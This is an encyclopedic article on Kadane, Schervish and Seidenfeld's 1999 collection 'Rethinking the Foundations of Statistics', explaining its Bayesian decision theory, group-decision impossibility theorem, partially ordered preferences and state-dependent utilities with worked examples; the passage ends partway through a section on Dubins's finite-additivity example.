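# Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics (1999), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld

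## The book: background, contents, introduction and reviews

*Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics* (1999) is a collection of sixteen papers on Bayesian decision theory by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, all of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Cambridge University Press published the 388-page volume in August 1999, in its series Cambridge Studies in Probability, Induction, and Decision Theory. The papers first appeared between 1982 and 1996 in journals and edited volumes of statistics, philosophy and management science. The three added a general introduction for the book.

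Bayesian decision theory describes how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In its standard form, one decision maker has one probability distribution over states of the world and one utility function over outcomes. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask what remains of the theory when several such people cooperate, compete or look at the same data. They also drop some of the single-person theory's usual assumptions.

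Kadane and Schervish are statisticians, and Seidenfeld is a philosopher who works on statistics. According to Kadane's curriculum vitae (2022), Kadane earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1966, came to Carnegie Mellon in 1971 and headed its statistics department from 1972 to 1981. Since 1985 Kadane has held a chair named after the statistician Leonard J. Savage, with whom Kadane once supervised a doctoral thesis at Yale. The collection's title echoes Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Schervish joined the Carnegie Mellon department in 1979. Seidenfeld studied with the philosophers Henry Kyburg at Rochester and Isaac Levi at Columbia. Both let a person's uncertainty be represented by an interval or a set of probabilities instead of a single number, an idea that returns often in the book.

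### Expected utility, coherence and additivity

A Bayesian decision maker assigns a probability P(s) to each state s and a utility u to each outcome, then chooses the act a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all states of P(s) × u(a(s)). Suppose Ann is planning a party and gives rain a probability of 0.3. For her, an outdoor party has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor party has a utility of 6 either way. The outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so Ann chooses it. Bob has the same utilities but gives rain a probability of 0.5. For him, the outdoor party has an expected utility of only 5, so he chooses the indoor one.

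Neither has made a mistake. Each knows what to do alone, but the theory has no rule for a party they must hold together. In this case they could agree on the midpoint of their probabilities of rain, 0.4, which happens to make the two plans equally good. If they also disagreed about the utilities, no Bayesian compromise between them could respect every preference they share, short of letting one of them decide everything, as the opening paper proves.

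Coherence is the minimum that the theory demands of one person's beliefs. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti explained it through betting. Suppose someone names prices at which they will either buy or sell two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. If the prices are 40 cents and 70 cents, an opponent can sell this person both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If the prices added up to 90 cents, the opponent could buy both tickets, and the person would again lose 10 cents. Only prices that sum to $1 avoid a guaranteed loss. A Dutch Book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, though each looks acceptable by itself. A person is coherent if nobody can make a Dutch Book out of their prices or preferences.

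Coherence can also be described without bets. In an interview with Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler in *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (2022), Seidenfeld describes it roughly as respect for uniform dominance, which means that one should not prefer an act when some alternative does better, by at least a fixed margin, in every state. For example, buying neither ticket leaves one 10 cents better off than buying both, whether or not it rains.

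De Finetti's argument, which uses finitely many bets at a time, yields finite additivity, which says that the probability that one of finitely many exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Most textbooks also require countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of exclusive events. The two requirements differ for a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with no number favoured. If each number had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1 after finitely many terms. If each had probability 0, countable additivity would make the total 0, although some number is certain to be drawn. Countable additivity therefore rules out such a lottery, but finite additivity allows it. Every finite set of numbers then has probability 0, while the set of even numbers can have probability 1/2 and the set of all the numbers has probability 1.

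A probability of this sort is merely finitely additive. De Finetti was content with such probabilities, but they have an odd property called non-conglomerability. A partition divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. With a merely finitely additive probability, the probability of an event can lie outside the range of its probabilities given each cell.

### Savage's project and the general Introduction

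The best-known version of the single-person theory comes from Savage's 1954 book. In the *Introduction* to the collection, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld recall that Savage also set out to supply Bayesian foundations, in terms of expected utility, for the statistics then in use. This was frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it would err over many repetitions. R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and Abraham Wald had built most of it, and it had dominated British and American statistics since the 1930s.

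The attempt failed. In the second edition, in 1971, Savage wrote that a changed "climate of opinion" would "obliterate rather than restore" the earlier view of how the two schools were related. The problem was one of principle, because significance tests, hypothesis tests and confidence intervals all produce numbers, such as a confidence level, that agree with Bayesian theory only by accident and approximately.

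In a simple example of the clash, n measurements have normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and the true value is either 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1 (the alternative). Wrongly rejecting the null is as bad as wrongly accepting it. A Bayesian rejects the null when the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the data are under the alternative than under the null, exceeds the odds that the Bayesian gave the null beforehand. Those odds do not depend on n. The conventional 5 per cent test rejects the null whenever the average measurement exceeds 1.645/√n, and at that threshold the likelihood ratio is exp(1.645√n − n/2).

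With 4 measurements, a statistician who always uses the 5 per cent level acts like someone who began by thinking the null about 3.6 times as probable as the alternative. With 25 measurements that ratio is about 1/72. With 100 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, as if the statistician had all but ruled the null out before seeing any data, so no single prior opinion fits all three cases.

In the interview with Augustin and colleagues, Seidenfeld makes the general point that as the sample grows, a test at a fixed level commits its user to an ever more extreme prior, under which there is little reason to run the test. In papers that came after the collection, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld worked out a way to measure how incoherent this practice is, and were surprised to find that it is not very incoherent. Seidenfeld now objects to the implied prior rather than to the size of the sure loss.

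Savage died in 1971, the year of the second edition. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld think statisticians have since come to understand the extent of the conflict much better. Practising statisticians already knew informally of some weaknesses in frequentist methods, and the Bayesian point of view provided a theoretical basis for them. The Introduction gives the example of conditional inference, particularly whether to condition on an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the quantity under study.

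A standard illustration goes back to the British statistician David Cox. A coin toss decides which of two instruments will make a measurement, one with a standard error of 1 and the other with a standard error of 10. Suppose the toss selects the more precise instrument. Averaged over both possible results of the toss, the typical error is √((1 + 100)/2), or about 7.1, but given the instrument actually used, it is 1. Almost any working scientist would report 1, but a frequentist who evaluates the whole procedure over repetitions needs a special reason to ignore the unused instrument. The problem hardly arises for a Bayesian, because Bayesian inference conditions on everything observed, including the result of the toss.

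### A collaboration that began with de Finetti

In 1979 Kadane offered a graduate seminar on de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*. By Seidenfeld's account, the class covered about a chapter a week until around the fourth meeting, when it reached conditional probability. By then only Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who was teaching nearby at the University of Pittsburgh, were left. They spent the rest of the term on finite additivity and non-conglomerability, and did not get to chapter 5 that year. This work led to their first joint paper, published in 1984. The collection omits that paper but includes two other early papers on finite additivity.

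Seidenfeld left for Washington University in St Louis in 1981 and returned to Pittsburgh in 1985 as a founding member of Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, with an office up the hall from Kadane and Schervish. Their joint work then picked up pace, and twelve of the book's sixteen papers date from 1988 or later. Seidenfeld says the overarching theme of those years was "multi-agent versions of various aspects of Bayesian theory" and calls the 1999 book an early selection from the work.

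Carnegie Mellon University's page *Teddy Seidenfeld* states the aim more sharply. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld relax the norms of Bayesian theory so that one standard can govern both individuals who decide separately and the group agent they form when they cooperate. According to the page, strict Bayesian theory makes such a standard impossible. This is a stronger programme than working out what Bayesians should do in groups. If a rule of rationality holds for each member of a group but cannot hold for the group, the three take this as a reason to loosen the rule. Someone else might conclude that groups do not have to be rational in that sense, and would then take something different from the first part of the book.

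When asked about favourite tricks, Seidenfeld replied that he, Kadane and Schervish rely on patience instead, looking for the unstated premises in familiar arguments and then examining them. That describes the papers on single-person theory fairly well. It also explains why so much of a book about several decision makers is on the foundations of single-person theory.

### The sixteen papers

The book has three parts. The table lists each chapter with its original authors and place of publication. "All three" means Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, and dots mark a shortened title.

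| Chapter | Original authors | First published |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | | |
| 1.1 On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers | All three | *Journal of Philosophy*, 1989 |
| 1.2 Decisions without Ordering | All three | *Acting and Reflecting*, 1990 |
| 1.3 A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences | All three | *Annals of Statistics*, 1995 |
| **Part 2** | | |
| 2.1 Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities | Kadane, Winkler | *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1988 |
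| 2.2 State-Dependent Utilities | All three | *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1990 |
| 2.3 Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities | All three | *Management Science*, 1991 |
| 2.4 A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book | Seidenfeld, Schervish | *Philosophy of Science*, 1983 |
| 2.5 Statistical Implications of Finitely Additive Probability | All three | Essays in honour of de Finetti, 1986 |
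| **Part 3** | | |
| 3.1 Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games | Kadane, Larkey | *Management Science*, 1982 |
| 3.2 Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions | Kadane, Seidenfeld | *Knowledge, Belief, and Strategic Interaction*, 1992 |
| 3.3 A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games... | Schervish, Seidenfeld | Essays in honour of Arnold Zellner, 1996 |
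| 3.4 Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective | Kadane, Seidenfeld | *Journal of Statistical Planning and Inference*, 1990 |
| 3.5 Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators | Genest, McConway, Schervish | *Annals of Statistics*, 1986 |
| 3.6 An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence | Schervish, Seidenfeld | *Journal of Statistical Planning and Inference*, 1990 |
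| 3.7 Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion | All three | *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1996 |
| 3.8 When Several Bayesians Agree... | All three | *Philosophy of Science* supplement, 1996 |

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote only half of the chapters together. Five are by two of them, and three have outside authors: Robert Winkler, Patrick Larkey, and the pair Christian Genest and Kevin McConway.

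Part 1, "Decision Theory for Cooperative Decision Making", is about people who must make decisions together. It opens with the impossibility result for two Bayesians. The other two papers develop a theory of preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. A group can have such preferences if it ranks only what its members agree on. Ann and Bob, for instance, would have no joint ranking of the indoor and the outdoor party. Chapter 1.3, which sets out axioms for such preferences, is about sixty pages long and by far the longest in the book.

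Part 2, "The Truth about Consequences", deals mostly with the single decision maker and questions two assumptions. Savage's theory needs consequences, meaning prizes that have the same value in every state of the world. Chapters 2.1 to 2.3 show how much the link between a person's bets and beliefs depends on which prizes are treated as constant in value. Chapters 2.4 and 2.5 discuss probabilities that are merely finitely additive. De Finetti allowed these, but a person who holds them can face a sure loss when infinitely many bets are available.

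Part 3, "Non-Cooperative Decision Making, Inference, and Learning with Shared Evidence", has eight papers and is the most mixed. Some concern games, where the uncertainty is about what an opponent will do. Others are about evidence that several people share: whether a Bayesian has any reason to randomise an experiment, how to merge experts' opinions, and whether people who start with very different opinions will agree once they have seen enough of the same data. The last two papers address an old worry about experimenters who keep sampling until the data favour the conclusion they wanted.

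The publisher's description also gives the case of more than one rational decision maker as the overarching topic, but it sorts the contents differently, into four themes: cooperative decisions made at a single point in time; the representation and measurement of partially ordered preferences; non-cooperative decisions made in sequence; and rules for pooling opinions, together with the way sets of probabilities change as evidence comes in. All of Part 1 falls under the first two themes. Most of Part 3 falls under the last two, though randomisation fits neither very well.

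Part 2 has no theme of its own in this list. Chapter 2.3 belongs with the cooperative decisions, since it returns to the two Bayesians of chapter 1.1 without assuming constant prizes, but the list omits state-dependent utility and finite additivity. The chapters on those subjects are better read as a check on the tools used to study group decisions, though a reader interested mainly in group decisions might take them for a digression. Any claim that two people share a preference but differ in their probabilities assumes that a person's probabilities can be distinguished from their values, and in Part 2 the authors ask whether this is possible.

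### Reviews and later use

The book's influence is clearer from citations than from reviews. Matthias Hild (2003), of the Darden Graduate School of Business Administration, gave it a seven-page review in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. The publisher's listing quotes a review in *Choice*, an American magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, which found the material "well presented" and recommended it to philosophers, advanced graduate students and researchers. Publishers select favorable quotations, so this one is better evidence of the book's intended readership than of how its arguments were received.

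Philosophers of statistics sometimes cite the book as a standard statement of subjective Bayesianism, the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief and that statistical inference consists in updating them. One reviewer of Deborah Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), which defends error-based methods against this view, cited the collection this way and cited a book by Richard Royall as the counterpart for likelihoodism, the doctrine that evidence is a matter of likelihood ratios alone. The label fits the authors' starting point better than their results, because much of the book is about where the strict theory fails and what might replace it.

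Research on imprecise probability, which replaces a single distribution with a set of probabilities, has made heavier use of the book. The mathematics portal MaRDI lists works that cite *Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics*, and most of the titles belong to this field. They include papers on coherent choice functions, full conglomerability and queueing models that must remain reliable when probabilities are poorly known. A few are from other fields, including "Revised standards for statistical evidence" and "Aggregating expert judgement".

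Part of this audience has ties to Seidenfeld. The field's biennial conference first met in 1999, the year the book came out, and from 2009 to 2013 Seidenfeld was president of the society that organizes it. Several of the citing works on the MaRDI list, including the interview, are chapters of the 2022 volume in his honour.

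## Group decisions and incomplete preferences

Ann and Bob could compromise over their party because they disagreed only about the rain. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), the first paper in the collection, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish ask whether two people who also disagree about values can find a compromise. They require only that the compromise itself be Bayesian and satisfy the weak Pareto condition, which means that whenever both people strictly prefer one option to another, the compromise gives the preferred option the higher expected utility. Each person's own beliefs and values trivially meet both requirements, but adopting them would let that person settle every question, which is hardly a compromise.

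### The theorem

The options are horse lotteries, which Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Each one pays a lottery ticket with known odds, and the uncertain state determines which ticket. The two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but they rank at least two prizes in the same order when each prize is certain. Under these premises, the only Bayesian models that satisfy the weak Pareto condition are the two people's own preferences. No Bayesian model satisfies the strong Pareto condition, which also requires the group to prefer an option when one member strictly prefers it and the other is indifferent.

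In the paper's example, Dick gives an event E a probability of .1 and Jane gives it .3. They agree on which prize is best (utility 1) and which is worst (utility 0). A third prize, r, has a utility of .1 for Dick and .4 for Jane. The obvious compromise is to average their numbers, which gives E a probability of .2 and r a utility of .25.

Two acts, constructed for this report, show how averaging can fail to preserve a shared preference. Act A gives r with chance .8 if E happens, and the best prize with chance .035 if it does not. Act B gives the best prize with chance .215 if E happens, and r with chance .2 if it does not. Otherwise each act gives the worst prize. Dick values A at .1 × .8 × .1 + .9 × .035 = .0395, and B at .1 × .215 + .9 × .2 × .1, which is also .0395. Jane values both at .1205. If the chance of the best prize in A is raised by .005, whether or not E happens, both people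 strictly prefer the improved A to B, but the averaged agent does not.

| Beliefs and values | P(E) | Utility of r | Improved A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | .1 | .1 | .0445 | .0395 |
| Jane | .3 | .4 | .1255 | .1205 |
| Average of the two | .2 | .25 | .073 | .083 |
| Dick's probability, Jane's utility | .1 | .4 | .0685 | .0935 |
| Jane's probability, Dick's utility | .3 | .1 | .0535 | .0785 |

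For someone with probability p for E and utility u for r, B is worth more than the original A by .015 − (p − .2)(u − .25). That difference is zero for Dick and Jane, and positive for every other combination with p between .1 and .3 and u between .1 and .4. Improving A by .005 does not rule out candidates very close to Dick or Jane, but a small enough improvement does. Candidates outside those ranges contradict simpler preferences that Dick and Jane share. For instance, someone who gives E a probability of .35 would rather bet on E than take a one-in-three chance of the same prize, but Dick and Jane would both take the chance.

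The general proof uses the fact that expected utility is linear in the chances. All the utilities are scaled so that the two agreed prizes have the values 0 and 1. A standard result about linear functions then shows that a compromise satisfying the weak Pareto condition must assign every act a weighted average of the members' values, with weights w and 1 − w. The compromise's probability for E is therefore a weighted average of theirs, and so is its utility for r.

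If an act pays r when E happens and the worse agreed prize otherwise, a Bayesian must value it at the product of the two averages, but the weak Pareto condition requires the average of the two products. These values differ by w(1 − w) × (P₁(E) − P₂(E)) × (u₁(r) − u₂(r)). If the members disagree about both E and r, the difference is zero only when w is 0 or 1, so one member decides everything. With equal weights, Dick and Jane's act would have to be worth both .05 and .065.

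Even these two dictatorships fail the strong condition. Dick is indifferent between r and a 10 per cent chance of the best prize, while Jane prefers r. The condition therefore requires the group to prefer r, but a group that adopts Dick's view is indifferent. A group that adopts Jane's view fails in the same way, because she is indifferent between r and a 40 per cent chance of the best prize, while Dick prefers the 40 per cent chance.

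Comparing the strength of Dick's and Jane's desires would not help, because it could only guide the choice of weights, and every weighting that counts both people fails. Suppose the step from the worst prize to the best matters three times as much to Jane as to Dick. We might then give her three times his weight, but the difference would be .1875 × .2 × .3, or about .011, which is still not zero.

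This is one difference from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, where allowing such comparisons is a well-known way to avoid the conclusion. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If a rule works for every possible set of individual rankings, satisfies the weak Pareto condition, and ranks any two options only by how the members rank those two, then one person is a dictator. The 1989 theorem concerns one fixed pair of people, so it needs no assumption about how a rule would treat other people or other options. But it assumes more about the group's ranking, which must come from one probability distribution and one utility function. A sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that compromises remain rare even when a prize's value can vary with the state, at least if those values are identifiable.

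### Shared preferences with opposite reasons

Seidenfeld's teacher Isaac Levi also wanted one standard of rationality for individuals and groups, as Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, but he modelled groups differently. Levi represented an undecided agent by a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities. Both sets are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. For a group whose members disagree, the two sets contain all the members' probabilities and utilities respectively, along with the averages. An option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility for at least one pair of a probability and a utility from these sets.

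For Dick and Jane, the sets run from .1 to .3 and from .1 to .4, and Levi's rule allows every combination. B is therefore E-admissible in a choice between B and the improved A, although both people prefer A. Convexity is not the only cause, since the last two rows of the table show that combining one person's probability with the other's utility is enough to violate the weak Pareto condition, even without averaging.

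This was awkward for Levi, who had defended the rule in 1986 by appealing to Pareto principles. He replied in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999), tracing the dispute to a disagreement about how far belief and value are separable. Seidenfeld speculates that Levi's position goes back to an undergraduate lesson that "ought" does not follow from "is". If beliefs and values are independent, a group has reason to preserve its members' shared beliefs and their shared values, and Levi's sets preserve both. When Dick and Jane both think one event more probable than another, it is more probable under every probability in the set, and their shared rankings of prizes are preserved in the same way.

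Dick and Jane, however, prefer A for different reasons. Dick prefers A because he thinks it does better than B when E fails, contributing .0315 against B's .018 before the improvement. Jane prefers it because she thinks it does better when E happens, contributing .096 against .0645. Each thinks A is worse than B in the case where the other thinks it is better.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) trace the economic literature from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which covers people who face known probabilities. If a planner respects their shared preferences, the planner's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Known probabilities correspond to the case P₁ = P₂ in the proof above, where the difference vanishes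 for every weight. Mongin showed in 1995 that the result fails when beliefs differ.

Most later authors have weakened the Pareto condition. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues applied it only to acts that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The group then need not share Dick and Jane's preference for A, and the averaged agent becomes acceptable. Under this condition, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. Arithmetic averaging of beliefs does not fit well with Bayesian updating, so Franz Dietrich (2021) proved a similar theorem with geometric averages.

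Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both what a group should believe, which is a question of evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. Their own condition applies only to sequences of acts whose probabilities everyone comes closer and closer to agreeing on. It implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it does not determine the group's beliefs. It also covers many people who do not maximise expected utility. Yves Sprumont instead keeps the full Pareto condition and accepts that the group will not maximise expected utility.

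*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995) mentions that restricting the Pareto condition would restore convexity, but calls this "a move we are not willing to make". It allows that the two people, Dick and Jane, may have talked, and assumes only that some differences remain. The refusal to restrict Pareto is most convincing when the members of the group bear the consequences themselves. If the decision belongs to Dick and Jane alone, both would sign a contract to exchange B for A, and it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could object. Levi and Mongin have the better case when a public body decides for other people and has to defend its beliefs as well as its choice.

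### Keeping independence, dropping ordering

A group that satisfies the weak Pareto condition and has no dictator cannot be a Bayesian decision maker, so it must give up at least one axiom of the theory. The two main candidates are ordering and independence. Ordering means that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent, and that these comparisons are transitive. Independence means that a preference between two options does not change when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

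Chapter 1.2, *Decisions Without Ordering* (1990), keeps independence because violating it permits a form of Dutch Book in sequential decisions. Many people violate independence by preferring a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75 per cent chance of nothing.

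Suppose such a person holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if a draw succeeds, and the draw has a 25 per cent chance of success. They pay a dollar to exchange it for a ticket that gives an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 if the same draw succeeds. If it does succeed, they pay another dollar to swap that chance for a sure $3,000. They end up with what the original ticket would have paid, less one dollar if the draw fails and two if it succeeds.

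The argument rules out every violation of independence only with added premises about how people should treat their own future choices. Someone who foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, and some defenders of these preferences hold that a rational person makes a plan and sticks to it.

A group that prefers only what all its members strictly prefer gives up ordering but still satisfies independence, because each member does. Its preferences are transitive but only partially ordered. *Decisions Without Ordering* shows that if the utilities are given, such a partial order of gambles leads to a set of probabilities, each of which gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility. If the probabilities are given, the partial order leads to a set of lexicographic utilities, which rank options by one scale and use further scales only to break ties.

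### Axioms for partially ordered preferences

Chapter 1.3 takes on the harder case in which neither is given. The usual approach in robust Bayesian statistics starts from a class of prior distributions and a single loss function, and asks which conclusions hold for the whole class. Seidenfeld and colleagues start from preferences alone and recover whatever probabilities and utilities the preferences contain. They propose five axioms for strict preference among horse lotteries:

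1. Strict preference is transitive, and nobody strictly prefers an act to itself.
2. Preferences satisfy independence.
3. Preferences are continuous in the following sense. Suppose the acts M₁, M₂, ... approach M, the acts H₁, H₂, ... approach H, and the person prefers each Mₙ to the matching Hₙ. Then anyone who prefers N to M also prefers N to H, and anyone who prefers H to J also prefers M to J.
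4. A person prefers one lottery to another as constant acts exactly when they have the same preference between two acts that pay those lotteries in one state and agree in all others. This holds for every state that is not potentially null. A state is potentially null if the person has no preference between any acts that differ only there.
5. A limiting version of the fourth axiom holds in every state. It compares acts that pay the lotteries in one state and, in all other states, pay the worst prize with a chance that approaches 1.

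The third axiom replaces a more familiar one, which says that if r lies strictly between the worst prize and the best, some gamble between those two prizes is worse than r and another is better. The familiar axiom is too strong for partial preferences. A group might contain a member for every possible utility of r between 0 and 1. All of them rank r between the worst prize and the best, but they do not agree on how r compares with any gamble between those prizes.

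From the first three axioms, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld derive a convex set of utility functions defined on whole acts. They extend the partial order one act at a time, giving each act a utility from the interval that the existing preferences allow, until the ranking is complete. Each way of completing it yields one utility function in the set. Economists and statisticians usually prove such results by separating convex sets with a plane, but that method is not available for sets of probability and utility pairs, because these sets need not be convex. The set for Dick and Jane, for example, consists of two isolated points.

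Preferences that satisfy all five axioms can be represented by probabilities and "almost state-independent" utilities. A simple act is one that can yield only finitely many prizes. For any finite list of prizes and any small ε > 0, some pair of a probability and a utility both fits the preferences over simple acts and gives each listed prize a utility that varies by at most ε across a set of states with total probability of at least 1 − ε.

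The example of Dick and Jane shows why the word "almost" is needed. Suppose the preferences they share are extended so that r is strictly better than a 10 per cent chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 40 per cent chance. Dick is indifferent in the first comparison and Jane in the second, so neither fits the extended preferences. By the 1989 theorem, nobody else with constant utilities fits them either, yet they satisfy all five axioms. An agent who values each act at 99 per cent of Dick's value plus 1 per cent of Jane's, for example, does fit them. This agent gives E a probability of .102 and values r at about .109 if E happens and .102 if it does not. Reducing Jane's share brings these two utilities as close together as one likes, but never makes them equal.

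The representation is also useful for a single person who has reported only some preferences. Another of the paper's examples has three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a prize r that has the same utility u in each. The reported preferences imply that p₂ < p₃ < u and p₁ < p₃u. Since the probabilities sum to 1, 1 < p₃(2 + u) < u(2 + u), so u must exceed √2 − 1, or about .414. Anyone with these preferences is therefore committed to preferring r to a 40 per cent chance of the best prize, even though they did not report that preference.

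### Choices the preferences leave open

The obvious objection to a theory of incomplete preferences is that it does not always determine what people should do. If Dick and Jane must choose between r and a 25 per cent chance of the best prize, Dick wants the chance and Jane wants r, so as a group they have no preference. They are not indifferent as a group, because raising the chance to 26 per cent would still leave them without a preference.

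It also creates a risk that the group will exchange the 26 per cent chance for r, and then r for the 25 per cent chance. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but it ends up with something that both members rank below what they had. This sequence is less damaging than the one with the $3,000 ticket, where the person strictly prefers each exchange and pays for it. A group that remembers what it gave up can decline the second exchange. But the axioms don't include a rule to remember, and they don't help a group that has to choose between r and the 25 per cent chance today.

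Later work has moved from comparing options two at a time to choosing from whole menus. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call a choice rule coherent if it admits exactly the options that maximise expected utility under at least one pair in a fixed set of probability and utility pairs. This is Levi's E-admissibility without the requirement that the sets of probabilities and utilities be separate and convex. When the set contains just Dick's pair and Jane's pair, this rule admits only the improved A and rejects B.

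Choices among three or more options can also show differences that pairwise preferences do not. Suppose two people, for whom utility is proportional to money, give an event probabilities of .25 and .75. They must choose between $100 if the event happens, $100 if it does not, and a sure $55. One would choose the first bet and the other the second, so the sure $55 is inadmissible. If we add every probability in between, as Levi would, the $55 becomes admissible, because it is the best option for someone whose probability is .5. Yet the two sets of probabilities generate the same strict preferences between pairs of options. The coherent choice functions distinguish any two sets of probabilities, so they can express whether a group regards the intermediate opinions as live possibilities.

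Mathematicians working on imprecise probability have since developed both lines. In their preface, Augustin and colleagues call the analysis of decisions without ordering the first articulated study of sets of desirable gambles, which describe a person's uncertainty by listing the gambles they would accept. They also introduce a chapter on coherent choice functions without a continuity axiom, in which Enrique Miranda and Arthur Van Camp find that the main features of the representation do not hold in general but do in some important special cases.

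Another chapter, by Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Augustin, is more directly relevant to undecided choices. It measures the stability of an option's E-admissibility by the set of probabilities for which the option remains admissible. This may help a person whose opinions cover a range, since one option can be admissible across much more of that range than another, but it does little for a group of two like Dick and Jane, where each option has one supporter.

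## Constant prizes and finitely additive probability

The theorem about Dick and Jane assumes that each person's probability for E can be separated from what they want. The authors test this assumption in Part 2 of the collection, "The Truth about Consequences".

### Dollars and yen

In the theories of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann, a person's preferences determine a single probability distribution. Chapter 2.2, *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), shows that this uniqueness depends on first deciding which prizes count as constant in value.

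Suppose someone's choices fit a probability P and a utility U, where U(s, x) is the value of prize x in state s. Take any other distribution Q that gives positive probability to the same states, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). The new expected utility of an act a is the sum over all states of Q(s) × U(s, a(s)) × P(s)/Q(s). Q cancels, leaving the sum of P(s) × U(s, a(s)), which is the old expected utility. Both models rank every act the same way, so we can't use the person's choices among acts to decide between them.

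Rejecting the rescaled models and keeping only those in which prizes have constant values can still leave more than one model. In the chapter's example, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and a person is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays $1 if a particular rate occurs. If dollars are constant in value, the person's probability for each rate is 1/3. But the same person would prefer a ticket that pays 100 yen at the first rate to one that pays 100 yen at the third, because 100 yen buys more dollars at the first rate. An observer who takes yen to be constant in value will conclude that the person considers the first rate more probable than the third.

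| Yen to the dollar | Dollar value of 100 yen | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | .333 | .405 |
| 125 | .80 | .333 | .324 |
| 150 | .67 | .333 | .270 |

The last column is the second column divided by its total. We cannot tell from the person's preferences among the tickets whether either currency is really constant. It may be that neither is, and that what matters is what the money buys, but that is a judgement about the person's values.

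The problem also arises in practice when someone pays experts for their probabilities. In chapter 2.1, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Robert Winkler study three methods. In the lottery method, the questioner finds the known chance of winning a prize that the expert considers as attractive as receiving the same prize if event A happens. A scoring rule pays the expert according to how close a stated probability comes to the outcome. In the third method, the expert gives a price for a promissory note that pays if A happens. All three recover the expert's probability when utility is linear in money. If utility is not linear but the expert has nothing else at stake in A, the lottery method still works, while the other two are exact only in the limit as the payments approach zero.

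A person's other stakes in an event can distort all three methods. Suppose a farmer gives hail a probability of .2, and her wealth will be $50,000 if it hails and $100,000 if it does not. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if it hails. She would pay about 33 cents for a note worth $1 if it hails, since .2 × 2/(.2 × 2 + .8 × 1) = 1/3, and the other methods give the same figure when the payments are small. Kadane and Winkler found the most extreme distortion in a market at equilibrium. Traders adjust their holdings until one more small claim on A is worth its market price to them, so a small bet reveals that price instead of the trader's probability for A.

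Rescaling also appears to allow a compromise between Dick and Jane. The equal average of their valuations fits an agent who gives E a probability of .2 and values r at .325 if E happens and about .231 if it does not. Chapter 2.3, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, finds a continuum of such compromises when the axiom of state-independent utility is dropped. But the .2 is arbitrary, because a different rescaling could give E any other probability strictly between 0 and 1. To determine the probability, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld adapt a method of Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, which also considers how the person would choose if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. Those hypothetical choices show how a prize's value changes from state to state. When they are taken into account, the compromises disappear except under very restrictive conditions.

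### Dubins's example

Constant prizes also matter to the dispute over finite additivity. Chapter 2.4, *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983), by Seidenfeld and Schervish, uses an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins. A fair coin decides whether J = 1. If J ≠ 1, someone tosses a second coin until it lands heads, and I is the number of tosses. If J = 1, I is equally likely to come from the same procedure or from de Finetti's lottery, which draws a positive whole number without favouring any.

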